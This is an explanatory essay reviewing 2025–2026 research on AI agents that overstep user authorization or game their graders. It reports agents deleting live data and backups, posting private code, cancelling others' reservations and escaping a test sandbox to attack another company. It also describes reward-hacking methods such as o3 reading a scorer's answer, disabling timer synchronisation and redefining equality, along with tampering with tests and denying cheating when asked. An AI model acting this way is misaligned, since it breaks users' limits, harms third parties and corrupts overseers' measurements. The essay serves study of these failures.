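The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. For runs in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the results that the same agent got with complete instructions. This assumes that an answer would have supplied everything missing. Even so, the substitution barely improves the results when the rules are absent, since an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no reason to ask about it.

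### Needs the user hasn't noticed

Sometimes the user couldn't answer an agent's question, but the project contains the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but obviously wants to charge for each order only once.

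Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this sort. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from files, records or experiments, and the opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements in 60.9% to 82.8% of tasks when given full instructions, and in 3.1% to 28.1% when given the partial instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. A simulated user then described problems with the work, such as a double charge, and the agents could try again. After four attempts, success rates ranged from 23.4% to 62.5%.

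The agents often had the evidence they needed. In an audit of 100 failed runs, the researchers found 25 in which the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. In another 21, the agent ran a check that showed the fault but never fixed it.

The researchers designed these tasks around gaps in the instructions, so the success rates don't show how well agents do in ordinary use. But such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the work needed. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

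### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent can also complete a task but do things along the way that the user didn't authorize. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of this and builds 286 tasks from them, in areas including office work, travel and online shopping. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

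In 6,864 runs with four models, Zhang and colleagues found that agents went beyond their authorisation 19.2% of the time. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both in the same harness. They go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of these oversteps, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

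The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference to how often they overstepped (19.3% against 19.1%). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see.

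In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs with and without a passage stating what the user had agreed to. On matched jobs, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. It could respect a written boundary but could not be relied on to infer one. In one job, the user asked it to tidy a folder that contained some junk and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and it deleted every file.

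Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. The harness that stops to ask before continuing had much lower rates than the others. A user can therefore reduce overreach without making the model better at understanding requests.

Customer-service agents usually have a written policy to follow. Ji and colleagues note that τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers, scores whether an agent follows explicit rules. A high score is good evidence that an agent obeys stated rules, but weak evidence of how it handles a request the rules don't cover. The shopping and travel tasks of Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing that.

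### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a single measure for such failures, the Genie coefficient. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. Human judges would apply the law's standard of a reasonable person, deciding whether the agent did what such a person would have taken the request to mean.

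They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes the request literally and delivers something the user never wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie pursues the right goal but harms other people or things to reach it. Asked for a concert ticket, it might rent computers that pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else in the queue. An agent can fail in both ways at once. Plain errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, don't count, and neither do attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent.

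The tests would take place in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Judges would score the two failures separately and together, base the scores on the agent's worst behaviour, and count harmful failures more heavily the more harm they do. Testers would run the same model in harnesses that allow it different amounts of freedom. They would also record whether the agent completed its tasks, since it could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing or by asking endless questions.

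Schneier and Raghavan don't give a formula, but a simple one that fits their description is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,x_i}{\sum_i h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the harm that task $i$ makes possible and $x_i$ is 1 if the agent caused it in any of several runs, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three tasks have harms of 1, 1 and 8. An agent that fails only the last one has failed a third of the tasks, but its $G$ is 0.8. Counting the worst run also exposes rare failures. An agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs will do so at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time.

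A score like this would help buyers compare agents, but it wouldn't show developers what to fix. The agent that changed the phone number may have misunderstood the request, or it may have known the user would object and chosen the easiest way to stop the calls anyway. Both would count as Dionysus failures, but better comprehension would prevent only the first.

The EHO Musings blog post *The Genie Problem* (2026) argues that the proposal focuses on the wrong problem. Schneier and Raghavan's example of modern agent behaviour comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who spent two days with Anthropic's Claude Fable and called it "relentlessly proactive". Willison asked it to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. Fable found the bug, but to do so it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local server to collect measurements. EHO Musings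 asks why anyone had let it do all that unobserved, and argues that an agent should propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval, and that tests should measure whether it seeks approval before a consequential step.

Approval is easier to observe than reasonableness. But the post's claim that Schneier and Raghavan rely only on clear instructions and well-aligned models is unfair, because they want to find out which limits in the harness work and then require them. Constant approval also has a weakness if people approve 93% of what they see. Fable evidently understood the task. It acted as if Willison wouldn't mind the extra work, and nothing in the story suggests that it harmed anyone, so being proactive is not enough to make an agent a genie.

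Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be accountable for the plain intent of their requests, and that an AI misbehaves when it betrays a request's reasonable meaning. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that people who choose an unreliable tool should answer for the results, as a company should if it builds a bridge with bad steel. Another doubted that tests would predict much, because an AI may be able to tell when it is being tested.

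### Is unstated context beyond AI's skills?

Test results don't support the flat claim by Schneier and Raghavan, in their later essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, that grasping the unstated context that makes a request sensible "is not yet among" AI's skills. In the tasks of Liu and colleagues, the opening instruction covered on average less than one requirement in five, yet the leading models met 42% to 69% of the requirements at the first attempt. Some of that came from ordinary competent work, because the same models met 26% to 50% when told to infer nothing. The remaining 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, came from treating the instruction as evidence of what the user needed.

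So agents have the skill but use it unreliably. That is still a serious problem, because someone who delegates a task needs all of the important conditions met, and the models managed that in at most 28% of these tasks. Schneier and Raghavan have a stronger case when they say that a benchmark can count a task as completed without measuring how the agent completed it.

### Three incidents

In April 2026, an agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted the database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on. The agent was doing a routine task, which Qu and colleagues describe as a migration. According to Ji and colleagues, it was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy used for testing, but acted on the live system. On either account, the agent had no reason to think anyone wanted the live data destroyed. Ji and colleagues' version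 fits a wrong guess about what the deletion would affect, similar to the runs in which agents chose a likely object without checking. A rule in the harness against deleting live data would have been a better safeguard than a more carefully worded request.

In a case reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class. Schneier and Raghavan write that it worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. The Register's story, which Schneier and Raghavan link to, has the agent hacking a waiting list to move the man up. Either way, the agent understood that he wanted a place in the class. It probably also had enough information to see that the place would come at someone else's expense, so this looks less like a misunderstanding than a decision to go ahead. But neither description includes the agent's reasoning, and it may never have considered whether its user would object. (Their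 other example, an OpenAI model that broke into a company to steal the answers to a test, is a case of cheating on a scored task.)

Schneier has since warned against treating every such story as an attack, in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026). He discusses headlines about an OpenAI agent that "hacked" an Australian government health agency. The agents' task was to find the average public spending per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. When the agency's site blocked their download, one of them sent it code to test for a security hole, but the firewall blocked the code. They then got the file from another of the agency's servers. The file was public, so they exposed no secrets, and Schneier thinks the phrase "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions. Still, the agents had correctly understood which figure to find, and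 they kept going after the site blocked the download.

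## Why do models break instructions they understand?

An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread the request. Misreading is a less likely explanation when an agent is asked to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead, because anyone who knows what tests are for knows that the user didn't want this. Reward hacking like this is therefore a good check on whether a model acts on what it understands. The boat-racing agent that circled in the lagoon had no concept of a race, but a language model can explain what a race is, so if it did the same thing, ignorance would probably not be the reason.

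### What o3 did and how it answered

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) contains the best-known evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was measuring how well they could write software and do AI research. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring script timed the program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program found the answer the script had already calculated, by searching the script as it ran, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true.

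o3 exploited the scoring far more often on some tasks than on others. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, it did so in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of hard research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one task it happened in every run. RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, which may have given it the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with a different harness.

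METR then asked o3 about one of its plans: did it adhere to the user's intention? o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so o3 may not have recognised all of them as cheating. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and it knew of only one who had cheated in this way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

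This kind of questioning depends on the model answering honestly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model that denies cheating may have misread the task or may be hiding what it did, so experiments that change the task or the instructions are better evidence.

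### Did the prompts invite it?

Some test prompts seem to permit the exploit, so a model that uses it may have understood them correctly. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an agent had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for it, on a computer where it could edit the game's files. Critics pointed out that the prompt included an instruction to look around first and never mentioned a tournament or a test of chess skill. Programmers often have good reasons to edit a game file. A model that can't expect to beat Stockfish might reasonably interpret the task as a puzzle. METR acknowledges that models may interpret some of its tasks this way too.

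Researchers can test this explanation by telling the model not to cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a repeat of the chess experiment with different sentences added to the prompt. o3 tried to tamper with the game in 72% of runs under the original prompt and 76% when told to win at all costs, but only 12% when asked not to cheat. The critics had a point, since much of the tampering evidently depended on the prompt not forbidding it, but their explanation doesn't account for the runs in which o3 was asked not to cheat and still tried. Three Claude models never tampered under the original prompt, although they may have interpreted it differently.

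The critics' explanation does worse on one of METR's research tasks. The model has to speed up a script that trains a language model, and the result must closely match a reference copy. The shortcut is to skip the training and hand in the reference copy. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned an exploit |
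|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each row covers 20 runs, so the differences between rows could be due to chance. But o3 planned an exploit in most runs after being told not to, which is too often to be chance.

A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 exploited the same task in ten out of ten runs. Clarifying what the user wanted, by telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, made no difference. The exploits fell to three in ten when o3 was warned that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, which told it more about what would count as success. Ten runs are few, but this is what one would expect from a model guided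 more by the score than by the request.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a much larger experiment of this kind, with 22 models and 23 security challenges. A model has to break into something to complete such a challenge, so solving and cheating can be hard to tell apart. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by looking up published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and said that cheating meant automatic failure. An unclear prompt could therefore account for at most about three-quarters of the cheating. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

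In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark escaped from their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. An unclear prompt couldn't excuse this either, because although a security exercise permits some hacking, nobody could reasonably take it as permission to attack another company.

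### Tasks with no honest solution

The cleanest way to remove the ambiguity is to set a task that nobody can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version they altered a single expected answer, so that, for example, a program could pass only by classifying 7 as not prime. In another they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy, so that the same function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any program that passed had cheated.

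A test with an altered answer might mean that the user had changed their mind about the specification, but this can't explain two contradictory tests, because no user wants a function that gives two different answers to the same question. Yet on large software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and in 76% of those with one altered answer. On short, self-contained puzzles, it cheated in only 2.9% of the tasks with an altered answer.

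Even the cheating that looks like overly literal obedience broke the literal instructions as well as their intent. The prompt explicitly prohibited both modifying the tests and shaping code around them. Claude models mostly modified the tests anyway. OpenAI's models often wrote programs that recognised a particular test and gave the answer it expected, or that counted how often a test had called them and answered differently the second time. These programs complied with the ban on modifying tests, but they were still shaped around them.

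The wording of the prompt still mattered a great deal. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest. For o3, the strictest prompt lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%. One of the loose prompts asked the models only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, not to pass them, yet both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. On the large projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

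Zhong and colleagues then let the models submit a short message that asked for human help and ended the task. On the large projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A model has to notice that something is wrong before it can report it, so GPT-5 could apparently recognise most of these tasks as faulty. It still often cheated when it had no accepted way to finish without passing the tests.

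### Could comprehension explain the differences between models?

Programming tests may be a special case, because they give a model such a precise target. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) therefore uses eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, an email assistant has to decide whether its user should read a message that recommends a better email assistant. In a third, a customer-service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones.

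Every leading model tested exploited a majority of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. In one run, though, Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the script that would assess its work, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

Telling models at the time of the task not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The exploits almost disappeared in the sales setting but were harder to eliminate in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real users could not write such precise bans, because they would not know every possible exploit in advance. Yudkowsky's user faced the same difficulty when trying to list every bad way of getting the mother out of the building.

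Gray Swan, a security company, published rates for newer models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each agent by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
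| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order near the top could easily change, but the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of these failures could be misunderstandings. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary it should have respected, as well as if it tampers with a scorer. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. It may simply have failed to check whether anyone needed the file, like the overreaching agents in the previous section.

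But differences in comprehension are unlikely to explain most of an almost eightyfold gap. When Liu and colleagues tested how well eight leading models met requirements that users had mostly left unstated, the best did about 1.6 times as well as the worst. Their test did not cover all the same models, and a small, fast one such as Gemini 3.8 Flash may well read requests less carefully. Even so, it would have to misread more than half of its tasks to account for the gap.

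Two other findings also suggest that exploits don't come from misreading. If they did, more time to think should reduce them, but all the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at different reasoning settings exploited more at high effort than at low. The effect was weak and varied between tasks. More capable models should also cheat less, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5 was the most capable model that Zhong and colleagues tested and cheated a great deal, while newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero found similarly mixed results across several other studies. How much a model cheats seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how well it understands instructions.

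### What the reward attaches to

Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour without damaging a model's understanding. Suppose a model in training makes an honest attempt at a hard programming task 90% of the time and exploits the checker the other 10%. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and exploits always pass. As a simplification, let each round of training multiply the probability of each strategy by its average reward $r$ and then rescale the two so that they add up to 1. The odds of an exploit change as follows:

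$$\frac{p'_{\text{exploit}}}{p'_{\text{honest}}}=\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{honest}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{exploit}}}{r_{\text{honest}}}.$$

The odds start at 1 to 9 and grow fivefold each round. After three rounds, the model exploits the checker 93% of the time.

This formula doesn't include the user's wishes. The model may represent that the user would object, but the checker gives the same reward either way. Training can therefore leave that knowledge in place but weaken its effect on the model's behavior, so a language model could come to resemble Bensinger's genie that knows but doesn't care.

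If a task is easy enough that honest attempts always pass, an exploit earns the same reward as an honest attempt, and training doesn't change the odds of either. Exploits should therefore spread mostly through training on tasks that a model often fails. Once learned, they may also appear mainly on hard tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero's summary, models that behaved well on the standard tasks could start to exploit harder versions. Thaman also found that 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification in the model's reasoning, and suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model may thus convince itself that the permissive reading of its instructions is correct, and what it says about the user's wishes would then be partly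 a product of the training that taught it to exploit.

The formula also shows why withholding reward from detected exploits during training is risky. If a monitor catches 90% of exploits and gives them no reward, their average reward falls to 0.1, below the 0.2 for honest work, and training eliminates them. If it catches only half, exploits still average 0.5, and training keeps reinforcing the ones the monitor can't recognise. METR warns about this and suggests that developers respond to a detected exploit by fixing the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

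Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of exploits rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since before the training some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. The researchers also could not tell how much of the increase carried over from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning it encourages.

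### Thinking about the grader

Some models reason openly about how they will be graded. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of this habit, which it calls metagaming, a term for using knowledge from outside a game to choose moves in it. The researchers looked at o3 during reinforcement learning aimed only at making it more capable, before any safety training. In tests of its conduct, the share of responses in which o3 said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general also became more common on hard engineering tasks. Given an impossible programming task, o3 considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and elsewhere it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

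This reasoning is not cheating in itself. The researchers saw very few successful exploits in the training tasks over the same period, although the rate of bad behaviour rose or stayed high in many of the tests of o3's conduct. An honest exam candidate also benefits from thinking about what the examiner wants. But a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may behave differently when it doesn't.

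Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about the grader fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where the reasoning disappeared, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing it down. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's recent conversations with its coding agent.

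Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, trained versions of o3 to hold particular assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and more so as training went on. The researchers had taught the model what people wanted, so ignorance of it could not have been the cause.

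### When the instruction allows the exploit

The meaning of an instruction can still affect what a model learns from reward. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit their training tasks became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

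A more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. If a prompt asks for honest work but the reward goes to an exploit, training strengthens a habit of ignoring what people ask for when doing so earns reward. If the prompt allows the exploit, the same action earns the same reward without breaking an instruction, so training is less likely to teach the model that instructions don't matter.

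This method works only on a system that understands language. Telling the program steering the boat in the lagoon that circling was fine would have changed nothing, because it could not connect the sentence with its actions. A language model enters training with a grasp of human communication, which affects what it learns from a reward. The method does not fix the faulty checker. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why it works and that later research has found gaps in it. The researchers who proposed it recommend using it alongside other protections.

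## Does training on reward wear away what imitation taught?

A model can understand a task and still cheat on it, but reward training might also damage the understanding itself. It adjusts the same numbers that store what the model learned from human text, and a reward for winning a game or solving an equation does not directly protect that knowledge. If enough of it were lost, the model would misread requests, and people would again have to spell out every condition.

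### When only a partner has to understand

The clearest losses appear in small, early systems that learned to write from people and then practised with each other. Their wording moved away from human usage, a change researchers call language drift, because their reward depended only on whether they succeeded at the task.

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Neither person knew what the items were worth to the other. A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of what it won. When both copies kept learning, they diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one copy and trained the other with one update on the human conversations after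 every four on reward.

With these precautions, the agent outscored the frozen copy by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, and people could still talk to it. But a version that also planned ahead often opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Its English was fluent, but it apparently used those words to make acceptance more likely, not to accept an offer, because in the human conversations they usually came just before the end.

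*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more exactly. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first was rewarded only for how well the second produced the correct German, and both kept learning. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, the German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one pair of networks, the first used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences. The German was still correct because the second had learned that "punk" meant "child". *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar fall of 10.2 points for the English in the same setup.

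The networks could improve without drifting. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network so that its English could not change, the German score still rose to 22.37, about three-quarters of the improvement seen without freezing.

They then tried to restore the English while both networks learned. Rewarding the first network for plausible English, as scored by a separate language model, brought the English score back up to 21.63. This reward protects fluency but not meaning. "Democracy is a political system" is good English, but useless if the message was supposed to be about two elephants and a lion. So the researchers also rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene. With both rewards, the English score reached 23.65, or 26.24 when the language model had learned from picture captions. The German score rose to about 27.9 in both cases, so keeping the English intelligible also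 helped with the task.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and the listener changed along with the speaker. A chatbot that called children punks would confuse its users and get lower scores from any grader that reads English. Drift seems more likely in text that nobody else has to understand, such as the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *R^3* (2026), a language model reasons about a robot's task and writes instructions for the robot. Reinforcement learning changed these instructions broadly when it started from the base model, but only locally when the model had first been trained towards an expert's instructions.

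### A penalty for moving away

Developers' usual safeguard is to charge the model for departing from its pretrained self. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward $r$ for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, $\rho$ is the probability that the pretrained model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over replies from the model in training, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model's probabilities have moved from the pretrained model's. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

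Suppose a French sentence describes a child on a rock. The pretrained model gives "a child on a rock" a probability of 0.2 and "a punk on a rock" a probability of 0.0001. The partner network translates "punk" more reliably, so the "punk" reply earns a reward of 2 and the "child" reply earns 1. If a model always gives the same reply, its KL divergence from the pretrained model is $\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the pretrained model's probability for that reply. The divergence is 1.61 for "child" and 9.21 for "punk".

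| $\beta$ | Score for "child" | Score for "punk" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | "punk" |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | "punk" |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | "child" |

The winner changes when $\beta$ is about 0.13. Below that, the extra reward is worth the departure from ordinary English.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty does in general. Maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. With the penalty, the ideal result is

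$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The pretrained model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, much as the pragmatic listener combined background knowledge with Ann's words. If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the ideal model as in the pretrained one. The penalty therefore preserves what the model learned in pretraining about matters that don't affect the reward, at least if training gets close to this ideal.

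Developers don't always use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason, omits it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this.

Reinforcement learning also has some tendency to stay close to the original model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either reward or supervised tuning on example answers, and then tested its older abilities, including following instructions. Reward training without a KL penalty left these abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised tuning that produced the same improvement on the new task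 damaged them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised tuning caused more forgetting than reward training.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to where the training answers come from. Reward training strengthens some of the model's own answers, whereas supervised tuning can pull it towards answers it would rarely have given. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the tuned and original models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot under either method. Further imitation can therefore wear away more of what a model has learned than reward training does, if the new answers are far from the model's own.

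### Does learning to reason make models less obedient?

Developers usually train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, and the model learns to write long working before it answers. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still follow instructions. They added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models obeyed every instruction on only 50.71% of the problems.

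A low score doesn't show that training lowered it, so the researchers also trained four models themselves and compared their scores before and after. The table gives the share of problems on which each model followed every instruction.

| Model | Before | After imitating another model's reasoning | After reward training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 9.52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 10.48% |
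| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 7.85% |

All four models obeyed on few problems to begin with, and every score fell, though most fell only slightly. The first model obeyed on 42 problems before reward training and 40 after. Only Qwen2.5 7B lost much, dropping from 67 problems to 44, and it lost more from imitating reasoning than from training on reward. A small extra reward for laying out its reasoning in the right format brought its score back up to 14.52%.

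Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues gave another model further reward training and let it write up to 8,000 tokens, its compliance fell from 17.14% to 14.29%. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 19.05%, but the model became worse at mathematics.

Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Since a reminder can't restore a lost ability, at least some of these failures happened because the model lost track of an instruction it could still follow.

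Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that fewer than 25% of reasoning traces from open models complied with requests about their language, format or length. It is unclear how much this matters to someone who wants a correct answer. Breaking an explicit rule, such as a ban on commas, shows little about whether a model would notice a condition that the user left out.

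### Rewarding what a program can check

Training on reward can also improve instruction following when developers reward it directly. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on requests with added constraints that a short program could check, such as using a word at least three times. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval, a standard test of such constraints, and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench, their harder test with new kinds of constraint.

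Later developers have had similar results. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), instruction-following training after reward training on code raised five of six scores, one of them from 31.1 to 55.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench from training that used both programs and model judges.

But these programs check only whether a response literally meets a constraint, not whether it serves the purpose of the request. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many ordinary models prioritize the recipe, while those trained on checkable constraints tend to prioritize the constraint. After such training, their model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. A model asked to write a blog title inside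 double angle brackets can pass the check by returning the word "title" in those brackets.

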